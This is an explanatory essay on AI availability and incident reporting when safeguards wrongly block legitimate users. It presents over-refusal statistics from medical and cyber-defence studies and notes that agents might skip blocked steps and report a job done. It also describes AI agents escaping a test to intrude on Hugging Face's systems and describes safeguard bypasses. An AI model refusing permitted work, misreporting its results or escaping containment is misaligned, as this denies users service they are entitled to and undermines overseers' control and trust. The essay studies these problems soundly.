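# Availability in AI Regulation and Incident Reporting: When Safeguards Wrongly Cut Off Service

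## Availability, safeguards and incident reports

AI incident reporting means recording events in which an AI system caused harm, or nearly did, and passing the record to someone who can use it, such as a regulator or the keeper of a public database. Availability, an older idea from computer security, means that a service works for its legitimate users when they need it. The two have had little to do with each other, because people who worry about AI incidents have mostly worried about systems that do something bad. But losing a service can also hurt the people who rely on it, and sometimes a safeguard causes the loss. A safeguard here is any measure against misuse or accidents, from a filter on single requests to the withdrawal of a whole model.

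Two reports from 2026 describe opposite problems. In October, Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, reported that a family is suing OpenAI. The family alleges that ChatGPT coached a woman to cut back the epilepsy medication her doctor had prescribed, and that she died. In July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described how the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating a break-in on its own servers when the safeguards on commercial models blocked the work.

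Most people who have written rules for AI incidents had cases like the epilepsy lawsuit in mind. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) opens with a fairly typical list: a $25.6 million scam, help with planning explosives attacks, explicit deepfakes, and the accidental deletion of a company's code. In every example an AI did something harmful or helped someone else do it, and none involves harm from a model's refusal to help. But the paper's working definition is broader than its examples. It covers any event that led to real-world harm or could have, which on a plain reading includes a refusal that left someone worse off.

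### What availability means

Information security has three classic aims. Confidentiality means keeping information from people who should not see it, integrity means preventing improper changes to it, and availability means keeping it accessible to the people entitled to use it. NIST, the US standards institute, included all three in its rulebook for federal agencies, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004). The rulebook defines a loss of availability as "the disruption of access to or use of information or an information system", a definition that does not depend on the cause of the disruption.

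The same standard grades how bad a loss could be, and its top grade covers death and life-threatening injury for all three aims, including availability. In its example of a power plant's control system, a leak of the live sensor data would do no damage, while losing access to that data rates "high". Official US guidance has therefore reflected the idea that losing access can do more harm than a leak for over twenty years.

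NIST's glossary page *availability* lists about ten versions of the definition. An especially useful one here is "accessible and usable on demand by an authorized entity". "Usable" matters because a service can answer every request and still be useless for the task. "Authorized" matters because availability is measured only for people entitled to use the service, so a bank's website isn't "down" when a thief can't get past the login page.

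Engineers usually express availability as a percentage of time. A year has 8,760 hours, so a service promised to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 8.8 hours a year. Google's *Availability Table* gives the same figure, and each extra nine divides the allowed downtime by ten. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, listed its claude.ai service at 99.36% over the 90 days to 26 August 2026. Read as clock time, that is nearly 14 hours of downtime, where 99.9% would have allowed a little over two.

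*Embracing Risk*, a chapter from Google's book on running reliable services, explains that Google measures availability by the share of requests that succeed instead of by uptime, which works badly for a global service because some part of it is nearly always up. A system that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a target of 99.99% can fail 250 of them and still meet the target.

Neither measure is good at detecting a safeguard's mistakes. When a filter blocks a harmless question, the user normally gets a quick, well-formed refusal, which a meter that looks for server errors would most likely count as a success. Averages also don't show which users were wrongly blocked. If a service handles a million requests a day and wrongly blocks a thousand, it scores 99.9% even when the operator counts every block as a failure, and it could still be failing every request from one hospital's laboratory.

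### Four ways to lose a service

The most familiar cause is technical failure. On 13 November 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) status log, claude.ai, its coding tool and the interface that other companies' software uses to reach the models all ran badly for about two and a half hours. Some scheduled tasks started more than two hours late and others never ran. Around the same time, a fault at Microsoft broke Claude's mail and calendar tools for roughly 24 hours, which shows that a failure can also start outside the provider. These events are outages, meaning periods when a service is down or seriously impaired for many users, whatever the cause. The log's entries from 3 to 17 November contain no mention of a safeguard.

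Safeguards can also make mistakes. Many services run classifiers, automated checks that label a request or an answer as allowed or not allowed. When a classifier flags a harmless request, which is called a false positive, the user gets either a refusal or a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks on one of its strongest models by about 85% in the company's testing. The update stood to help people with everyday questions about lab results and symptoms, among others. The company presented the change as a substantial reduction in false positives, though some of the fallbacks it removed may not have been mistakes.

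Companies also withdraw services deliberately, which can be the right thing to do. Google's chapter describes a hypothetical contacts app that starts showing one user's private contacts to another, and recommends taking the whole service down while engineers find the bug. Other withdrawals have nothing to do with safety. Google used to close its advertising system for scheduled maintenance outside business hours, and counted that as planned downtime. A company might also retire a model because it costs too much to run.

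Finally, a government can order the loss of service. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Fortune (2026) reported. The order took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, and it restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The causes overlap in this case, because the order barred only foreign nationals and American users lost access because of how Anthropic had to comply.

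### When a loss is wrongful

Wrongful unavailability is the loss or degradation of service to a legitimate user because a safeguard acted when it should not have, or acted too broadly. The term excludes technical failures in which no safeguard acted, such as a server crash. A crash may result from carelessness or break a contract, and it may well deserve a report, but it belongs with general outages.

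It also leaves out correct refusals. If someone asks for a working attack on a hospital's network and the model declines, that person has not lost availability, because they were never authorized to use the model for that purpose. Authorization depends on the use as well as the account, so the same customer may be entitled to help with debugging but not with malware. It can also depend on who is asking. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, only to a small group of trusted partners doing defensive security work, so a request that is fine from one of them might be correctly refused if it came from someone outside the group.

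Blocks that the provider planned are an awkward case. Anthropic has written that it set Fable 5's security classifiers "to trigger on a set of requests that we know are likely benign". Classifiers miss things and people find ways to trick them, so the company also blocks harmless requests that are close to harmful ones, and a small error then lets through only harmless requests. Anthropic made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The classifier it added after the June order blocks, in over 99% of cases, the bypass technique that set off the dispute, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

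The system did what its designers intended, so in one sense those blocks are not errors, and the designers may have been right to accept them. But the programmer with an ordinary debugging question still lost the service. It seems best to call a block "wrongful" when it stops a legitimate user's harmless request, and to treat whether the provider was at fault for setting the classifier that way as a separate question. That question mostly comes up when somebody wants compensation.

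A narrower definition, covering only blocks that a reasonable provider would have avoided, would arguably fit the word "wrongful" better. But outsiders can't identify those blocks without knowing how often the classifier errs and what it prevents, and the provider holds that information. The drawback of the broad definition is that it makes wrongful unavailability extremely common, and most instances of it trivial.

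The test for withdrawals and government orders is mainly breadth. Taking down the leaking contacts app is not wrongful, since any user's data might be next, but keeping it down for a month after the repair would be. The June order is harder to judge because the facts are in dispute. Anthropic maintained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass had turned up only minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find, and that the government's letter gave no specifics. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, however. Still, American users lost access even though the order's terms did not cover them, which looks too broad however serious the danger was. It is much less clear that Anthropic was at fault.

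### The parts of a reporting rule

Any reporting rule must specify what kind of event triggers a report, how large the event must be, who reports it, to whom and by when, and whether the report is made public.

A harm, a malfunction, or a near miss, which is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, can trigger an incident report. The EU's AI Act uses harm as its trigger, defining a "serious incident" as one that leads to any of four listed kinds of damage. Wei and Heim argue for collecting near misses as well, because they are much more common and so provide more to learn from. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% did major harm. When a safeguard wrongly blocks a user who then finds another tool in time, that is a near miss, and a rule that requires damage would not cover it.

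The reporting threshold would probably be the most troublesome part of a rule for refusals. If the threshold is too low, there will be too many reports. Wei and Heim warn specifically about systems that fill up with product complaints, and an annoyed user's complaint about a refusal looks a lot like one. If the threshold is vague, companies exploit it to avoid reporting. Some US states excused firms from reporting data breaches when the stolen data was encrypted, and firms then kept quiet about breaches in which the thief also took the encryption key. States that closed the loophole saw about 13% fewer consumer complaints about breaches.

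Who should report a wrongful block depends on who knows about it, and that knowledge is split. The provider, the party that supplies the AI system, can see that a classifier fired but usually not why the user needed the answer. The user, or the deployer (a party that uses the system in its own work), knows what harm the delay did but may not know why it happened. They may also not notice the restriction, in which case they cannot report it. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would make one set of Fable 5's safeguards, which limited work on developing large language models, visible to users, and quoted a spokesperson as saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff."

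Users also tend to complain to the business they dealt with. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the shop or service provider, and only 10% had told a government agency. A regulator that relied on user complaints would hear about only a small fraction of cases.

Who receives reports affects how candid they are. American pilots and other aviation staff can report safety problems to a system run by NASA, which has no power to fine them. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. A railway scheme copied from it attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, so the design doesn't guarantee wide participation. Legal requirements help increase the number of reports. By one estimate, 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's main database come from device manufacturers that are required to file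 them.

On deadlines, Wei and Heim suggest a short first notice, followed by details once the company has investigated. Status pages already work roughly like this. At 13:09 UTC on 13 November, Anthropic posted that it was investigating a problem. It widened the list of affected products within the hour and declared the problem resolved at 15:38.

Publishing the details of an incident is riskier when a safeguard caused it than when a server crashed. An account of which harmless requests a classifier blocks, and how the provider then loosened it, might show an attacker what the classifier lets through. A rule could avoid this by requiring that the details go to a regulator and that only totals be published.

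### Reporting, compensation and a duty to serve

A law can impose a duty to report an incident, a duty to pay compensation for it, or a ban on the conduct that caused it, each without the others, though the three are easy to confuse.

A duty to report requires only that somebody be told about an event. It implies no fault and can cover events that prove justified, such as the contacts app outage. Compensation requires an injured party and a basis for payment, such as a contract. Google might promise its business customers 99.9% availability each quarter and accept penalties if it falls short. Customers could be paid under such a contract without any public report, while a company can post outages on a public status page without owing anyone compensation.

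A duty to serve goes further, because it limits the provider's freedom to refuse service. It is also the obligation most likely to conflict with safeguards, since a provider that must not turn away legitimate users has a reason to let more borderline requests through. Even so, the duty could hardly require perfect service. Google's engineers don't aim for 100% availability, because each improvement can cost a hundred times more than the one before, and most users would never notice the difference.

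Combining the obligations also has drawbacks. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely succeed at both helping an industry learn from its mistakes and punishing it for them, since people who expect a fine are slower to report. If every report of a wrongful block could also be used as evidence in a claim for damages, providers would have an incentive to classify very few of their blocks as wrongful.

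## How safeguards withhold service and how often they err

A hosted AI model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can check each request, train the model to refuse some of them, and check each answer before the user sees it. A harmless request can fail at any of these points. Anthropic has described its safeguards for Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, in some detail, but other providers' systems may well differ.

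### The path of a request

In the first check, the classifiers review everything the model reads, including files, web search results and the notes it keeps from earlier chats, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Someone who asks for a summary of a long document could therefore trip a classifier because of a paragraph they haven't read.

Anthropic screens Fable 5's cybersecurity traffic in two stages because checking every request carefully would take a lot of compute. According to the model's safety document, the *System Card* (2026), a "probe" screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model. The system combines the two results before it blocks anything. The probe can be oversensitive because its false alarms normally lead only to a second check. In a test of a similar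 design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second. Users see none of this unless the second stage blocks them, but the provider can log both results.

If the classifiers let a request through, the model may still decline it because of its training. It normally says so plainly, so the user knows it has refused. Researchers call it over-refusal when a model declines a request it should have answered, and this seems to be rare in Anthropic's recent models. Anthropic tested sensitive but harmless prompts in seven languages. Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 without the extra classifiers, refused 0.03% of them. Fable 5 refused 0.49% in the claude.ai app, where it also runs under standing instructions from Anthropic.

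A classifier can also stop an answer partway through. Cunningham and colleagues built one that checks the answer in batches as the model writes it. It reads the question too, because some harmful answers look innocent without it. Anthropic's guide *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard any text received before the block.

The result of a block depends mostly on how the user reached the model. In Anthropic's apps, the system usually reruns the request on an Opus model, shows a notice, and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and the same safeguard may then fire again because the original message is still part of the conversation. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the chat pauses instead, and the user can reword the message or manually send it to a weaker model. For a few kinds of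 request, such as attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, the system doesn't fall back to another model.

These notices were easier to miss in some tools than in others. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry at launch, and professional testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

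Developers who use the model through its API get no fallback unless they set one up. A blocked request comes back marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". If the block came early, the response contains no text. According to Anthropic, the model's own refusals can carry the same mark, so developers have to check the category to see whether a classifier was responsible. A developer who has set up a fallback can still get a refusal, because the system skips the fallback when the second model is overloaded.

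The provider can log the category, the model that answered and every attempt. For Fable 5 and similar models, Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives. A provider can also search stored traffic for patterns of misuse across many requests. If it concludes that an account is abusive, it can suspend the account, which blocks the user's harmless requests too.

### Rare harms and mistaken blocks

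Most of a classifier's blocks can be mistakes even when the classifier is very accurate. Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It blocks 990 harmful requests and 99,990 harmless ones, so about 99% of its blocks are mistakes.

A lower error rate helps less than one might expect:

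| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked | Share of blocks that are mistaken |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 99,990 | 990 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 990 | 91% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 990 | 50% |

When a classifier's error rate is one in a thousand, ten out of eleven of its blocks are still wrong. The error rate has to fall to one in ten thousand before about half of its blocks are right.

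Real systems fall within this range. Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, ran a classifier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on real traffic without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with the 0.38% that an earlier version had refused. Both rates include correct flags as well as mistakes. At 0.05%, the newer classifier would flag 5,000 of the 10 million requests in the example. Only 1,000 of the 10 million are harmful, so at least 4,000 of the flags would be mistakes. The 1,000 is invented, however, and outsiders have no good way to find the real number.

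A provider might reasonably accept the 1% error rate, even though it means blocking about 101 harmless requests for every harmful one stopped. The typical mistake may only mean that somebody spends a minute rewording a request, while the harmful request might have helped somebody build a biological weapon. Fallback makes mistakes less disruptive still. At launch, a Fable 5 user whose request fell back got an answer from Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, so their service was roughly what it had been the day before. Anthropic adds that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. A provider also can't just lower the error rate, because a classifier that flags fewer requests will usually miss more harmful ones.

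The example probably overstates how well the classifier works, because people with bad intentions keep trying after a request is blocked. On a test that asks a model to write working attacks on browser software, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, or 99.3%. But testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took only a few hours to find a way around the safeguards for single questions about hacking. They had not yet found a way to get reliable help with long attacks when Anthropic published the system card. The trade-off also depends on how much harm a mistaken block does, and an average of one minute could include a few people who lost access in the middle of an emergency.

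### What Anthropic has published about Fable 5

Anthropic reported at launch that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Most questions about biology and chemistry triggered a fallback by design. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gives an extreme example from the day after launch, when the question "What is protein?" caused a downgrade. Within days, the same question got a normal answer.

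The 5% figure is a share of sessions, so a long session with one fallback counts the same as one in which every request fell back. It also doesn't show how many fallbacks were mistaken, which matters most here. And it averages over very different users. A novelist might never have seen a fallback in June, while a microbiologist probably saw one on almost every request.

Results from several outside testers, collected in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, were just as uneven. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, while the team behind a test called Agents' Last Exam reported refusals on about 35%. Another firm, Vals AI, scored the model twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering whenever the model refused and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to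 74.92%, but it lowered the score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%, which took the model from second place to 94th.

Unlike the other safeguards, those on language-model development were at first invisible to users. According to the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), they would make Fable 5's answers to these requests less effective, for example by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity, and the requests would not fall back to another model. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

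Researchers objected loudly, and by 11 June Anthropic had replaced the hidden safeguards with a visible fallback to Opus. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quoted the company's warning that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The hidden safeguards had affected a tiny share of traffic, but only Anthropic could have counted their mistakes. Users given a deliberately weakened answer had no reason to try another tool, unlike users who see a refusal. They might also have blamed their own question or concluded that the model wasn't very good.

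The biology update in August was much larger. Anthropic rewrote the rules used to train its biology classifier, adding detailed exemptions for harmless uses, then consulted experts and retrained the classifier. This cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, though requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back. The company hasn't said how many fallbacks there were before or after. But if the new rules are right about what is harmless, roughly 85% of the biology fallbacks at launch were false positives. That may be the closest thing to a published error rate for Fable 5, though it covers only biology and comes from one company's tests.

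Anthropic evidently has better numbers than these, but its developer guide doesn't give them. According to the guide, Anthropic charges for some refusals that come before any text, including those in biology and language-model development, because it measures few false positives in these categories. It doesn't charge for such refusals in cybersecurity, so the error rate there is presumably higher. Anthropic reported that the later Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, although Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

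### Refusals in medicine

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, tested Fable 5, two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 on eight sets of medical and biological questions and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 20.0% of questions about research abstracts and 41.5% of questions about images of diseased tissue. The other three models refused at most 0.4% of the text questions.

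Fable 5 failed to correctly answer 258 of the 1,273 licensing-exam questions, mostly because it refused them. The other three models all answered 215 of those 258 correctly, so difficulty doesn't explain the pattern. The refusals clustered in questions about basic science, such as how a drug acts on a receptor, more than in questions about the care of particular patients.

The most extreme result came from a test of rare diseases, in which the model reads a list of symptoms and suggests ten diagnoses. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. Okonkwo and colleagues then removed the opening line of the prompt, which had described the model as a support system for a specialist physician, and retried the refused cases. Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them. In this second run, it refused 99.7% of the cases in a collection made up largely of severe inherited metabolic disorders in children, and 48.8%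 in a collection that included many autoimmune diseases in adults. The paper attributes these two rates to the first prompt, but the case counts match only the second. In the 104 cases Fable 5 answered in the second run, its first suggestion was right 39.4% of the time. The other models' first suggestions were right 21% to 28% of the time on the full set, though the 104 cases may have been easier than average.

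Almost nobody could do harm with the answer to a licensing-exam question, so it seems fair to treat nearly all of these blocks as false positives, even if Anthropic meant to block most of biology for now. But the study shows the safeguards at close to their worst, because Okonkwo and colleagues tested the model before the August update and through the API, where a refusal means no answer. They treat the missing fallback as a departure from Anthropic's announcement, but Anthropic had already explained in the system card that the API has none by default. In the app, Opus 4.8 would have answered instead, and it got 95.0% of the licensing-exam questions right in the same study. An app user would therefore have lost very little, while a hospital whose software used the API without a fallback would have lost about one answer in six.

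Current models typically refuse less often than this. *HealMed* (2026), an evaluation of medical question-answering, includes refusal rates for four models across nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the questions and Gemini-3-Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o had the highest overall rate, 0.44%, and refused 2% of questions in Zulu and none in English.

### Refusals in cyber defence

Security work is harder to judge, because defenders and attackers ask about the same things. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on 2,390 single-question conversations. These came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers.

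The models refused 12.2% of the requests, with Claude highest at 19.5% and Llama lowest at 6.6%. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained a word like "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of those that didn't. They most often refused requests for help making a system harder to attack (43.8%) and analyzing malware (34.3%), and they refused no requests for help reading logs.

The models refused students more often when the students explained that they were authorized. They refused 21.8% of requests with a phrase such as "blue team", the usual name for defenders, and 11.6% of requests without one. The wording itself seems to have had an effect, because refusals on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7% when Campbell and colleagues removed the explanations and kept the technical content. They suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of authority with people trying to trick them.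 Some of the difference may also have arisen because students explained themselves only when a request looked dubious.

The percentages are inexact, and the true figure is probably lower than 12.2%. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, and also counted vague, unhelpful answers. When three of them checked 200 responses by hand, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the automatic method had found 50%. The 12.2% can't be scaled down by the same proportion, because that sample clearly contained far more refusals than the full set.

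It is also debatable whether every refusal was a mistake. The study treats all the requests as legitimate because they came from the competition. One student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, which is reasonable practice for a contest and would be equally useful to an attacker. Refusing that student was a false positive, but it is hard to call the refusal unreasonable when the model had no information about the contest.

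### Exemptions for approved users

Anyone can type "I am authorized", so a provider that wants to treat defenders differently needs better evidence than the request itself. Anthropic verifies people or organizations in advance and loosens the safeguards on their accounts. Its Cyber Verification Program does this for defensive security work on the Opus models. According to Anthropic, a newer Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in that field versions of Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser limits on biology.

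In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude's coding tool to look for easy security improvements in a product the engineer was building. The tool found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer complained that applicants to the verification program must wait several business days for a decision, hand over a passport or other ID, and give up any exemption from data retention, and may still be turned down. The engineer finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

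This is one angry account, and checking identity seems a fair condition for looser limits on hacking tools. The delay is the more serious weakness. Verification suits those who know in advance they will need it, such as security firms and university laboratories. It helps much less when an ordinary company discovers a break-in on a Saturday. Hugging Face was blocked during a live investigation.

### Ordinary outages and status pages

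Engineers know a good deal about how AI services fail for technical reasons. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of the Microsoft incidents it covers. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 high-severity incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. A safeguard that blocks the wrong people does not clearly fit any of these four categories, though a badly set filter might count as a configuration failure.

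Anthropic listed 99.36% uptime for claude.ai over 90 days, which means the service was unavailable about 0.64% of the time. Fallbacks occurred in just under 5% of sessions, but that is a share of sessions rather than of time, so the two figures don't show whether safeguards interrupt people more often than outages do. An outage affects nearly everyone for a while, whereas a false positive affects particular people, can affect the same ones every day, and often leaves them with a weaker answer instead of none.

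Status pages are built around server crashes and overloads. These normally produce error codes, which a monitoring system can count. A classifier's refusal arrives with code 200, the web's standard signal for success, so a monitor that looks only for errors misses it. Anthropic tells developers to expect "a normal response, not an error", and the answer is empty if the classifier stepped in before the model had written anything.

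A deployer's own software can make the same mistake and pass along a blank answer because nothing appeared to go wrong. Campbell and colleagues worry about this happening with AI agents that respond to break-ins on their own. A person who gets a refusal can reword the question, but an agent might skip the blocked step and report that the job is done.

Both the provider and the deployer could count refusals, since each blocked response is marked. Estimating how many were mistaken takes more work, because someone has to read a sample of the blocked requests and decide which ones the model should have answered.

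## Two cases from 2026 in which access was lost

In June 2026, a government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everybody. In July, Hugging Face's security staff found that commercial models would not help them investigate a break-in. People on several sides of the argument over AI safeguards have cited these cases, but there is less evidence of serious harm in either than the attention they received suggests.

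### The Hugging Face lockout

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of their actions. It wanted AI to read the whole log and work out the order of events, which credentials the agents had touched, and which actions were decoys.

The staff first tried commercial models through their APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The blocked tasks involved malware analysis and incident response, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

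Hugging Face didn't name the models at first. On 27 July it published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Forlini reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they "refused a large part of that work". They apparently did some of it, but since Opus refused too, a fallback from Fable to Opus might not have helped much.

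The public evidence for these refusals comes from Hugging Face, which has an interest in the story. Its business is built around open models, and Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has opposed restrictions on them. The account is still easy to believe, because a request containing a log full of live attack code must look very suspicious. The investigators were entitled to read their own logs, so the block was wrongful in the broad sense, though a human reviewer seeing only the text might have made the same mistake.

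### How much time Hugging Face lost

After the refusals, Hugging Face ran the analysis on its own machines using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face gave no figure for the delay in its first disclosure. The company wrote that AI let it do in hours what would usually take days, but that seems to be a comparison with doing the analysis by hand, so it doesn't show how much sooner the work would have finished if Opus and Fable had not refused.

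Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and by then GLM-5.2 had already analyzed the log. The refusals therefore can't have delayed the analysis by more than three or four days, and the delay was probably much shorter.

Even a few hours could matter in an investigation like this, because a company can't be sure it has revoked all the credentials an intruder has touched until it knows which ones they are. But the attack ended on 13 July, around the time Hugging Face detected it, so the intruder may already have gone when the models refused to help. In its disclosure, the company doesn't attribute any stolen data or further damage to the refusals. It also says the switch had the advantage of keeping the attack data, and the credentials in it, on its own systems.

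Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, and added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Delangue went further in an interview with Forlini, arguing that defenders need tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code or flag their accounts during an attack. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, wrote that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security". The guardrails did block defensive work, but that doesn't show that the defence turned out any worse.

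### How the providers responded

Hugging Face said it was sharing its experience with the providers concerned. OpenAI, whose models had carried out the intrusion, responded to the wider incident partly by adding Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber program for vetted security users. This may help next time, but it's an odd remedy because the refusals that Hugging Face later described came from Anthropic's models.

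Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program already existed. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) reproduced a block message from April that directed the user to the application form. But the wait was several business days, so Hugging Face might well have finished the investigation before hearing back.

In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic examined GLM-5.3, the successor to the model Hugging Face had used. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers concluded that the release had significantly increased what malicious users could do, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too. The study was not a reply to Hugging Face, and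 Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the findings show why a provider might hesitate to offer everyone the freedom that Hugging Face needed.

### Talos and the "safety penalty"

The lockout soon became the main example in a broader argument, made in *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026). Bianco wrote it for Talos, the security research group of Cisco, which sells security products and incident-response services. He uses "safety penalty" to mean the friction that arises when safeguards meant to protect the public obstruct legitimate security work. Each refusal forces an analyst to do the job by hand, and the time this takes can't be recovered during a live attack.

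Bianco argues that attackers avoid this problem because they can choose an open-weight model that rarely refuses or remove the safety training from one. He concedes that the restrictions used to be worth accepting, since the best hosted models were far ahead. In his view, open models have now closed most of that gap, so defenders increasingly put up with the restrictions without getting a better model in return. He recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse and keep an alternative ready. He calls the goal "operational sovereignty", meaning the organization has the final say over what its AI may do.

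This is a security vendor's view, and the evidence for it is mixed. Bianco writes that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response, but he doesn't say by how much. He is more persuasive about who could have switched, because Hugging Face, unlike most companies, hosts open models as a business. One commenter under Hugging Face's disclosure insisted that four small machines were enough to run GLM-5.2, but someone would still have to set them up and test them before the emergency.

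The claim that safeguards don't hinder attackers at all looks too strong. An attacker who wants the most capable hosted model still has to get past its safeguards, and a lead of a few months can be valuable. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, about five months passed between its announcement and their analysis of GLM-5.3, which they consider similarly strong at building attacks. In that time, the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is Anthropic's own account of its policy, and it concerns limited release more than filters on single requests, but it suggests that restrictions can hinder attackers even if the effect wears off.

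Bianco's advice to measure refusals seems sensible whoever is right. A company that recorded when each request failed and when the work resumed could calculate the delay.

### The June suspension

The export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the models' release. It barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic shut out everyone else because it couldn't check users' nationality.

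Customers had essentially no notice, since Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day. Its other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8.

The government cited national security. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) described two reported triggers: worries about Chinese access to Mythos and a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

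Sacks's account is less favourable to Anthropic. He said the company had "refused" to fix the bypass before the government acted, according to a Tom's Hardware headline cited by the security firm Aviatrix. If so, Anthropic knew about the problem before Friday evening, even if its customers didn't.

### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic complied but objected to both the standard and the process. It argued that a narrow bypass shouldn't be enough to recall a commercial model, because no provider can yet make its safeguards perfect. It wrote that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity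 Experts* reported that some export-control experts went further and argued that the government had no legal authority for the order.

The argument about the standard isn't decisive. If nobody could secure a sufficiently dangerous model, that would be a reason to keep it off the market. A government might also reasonably stop access first and investigate afterwards, without publishing the details of a weakness that people could still exploit.

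The later evidence mostly favours Anthropic, but it also comes from Anthropic. The company's tests confirmed its early claim that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic also wrote that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why the models had to stay off for more than two weeks.

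### How access came back

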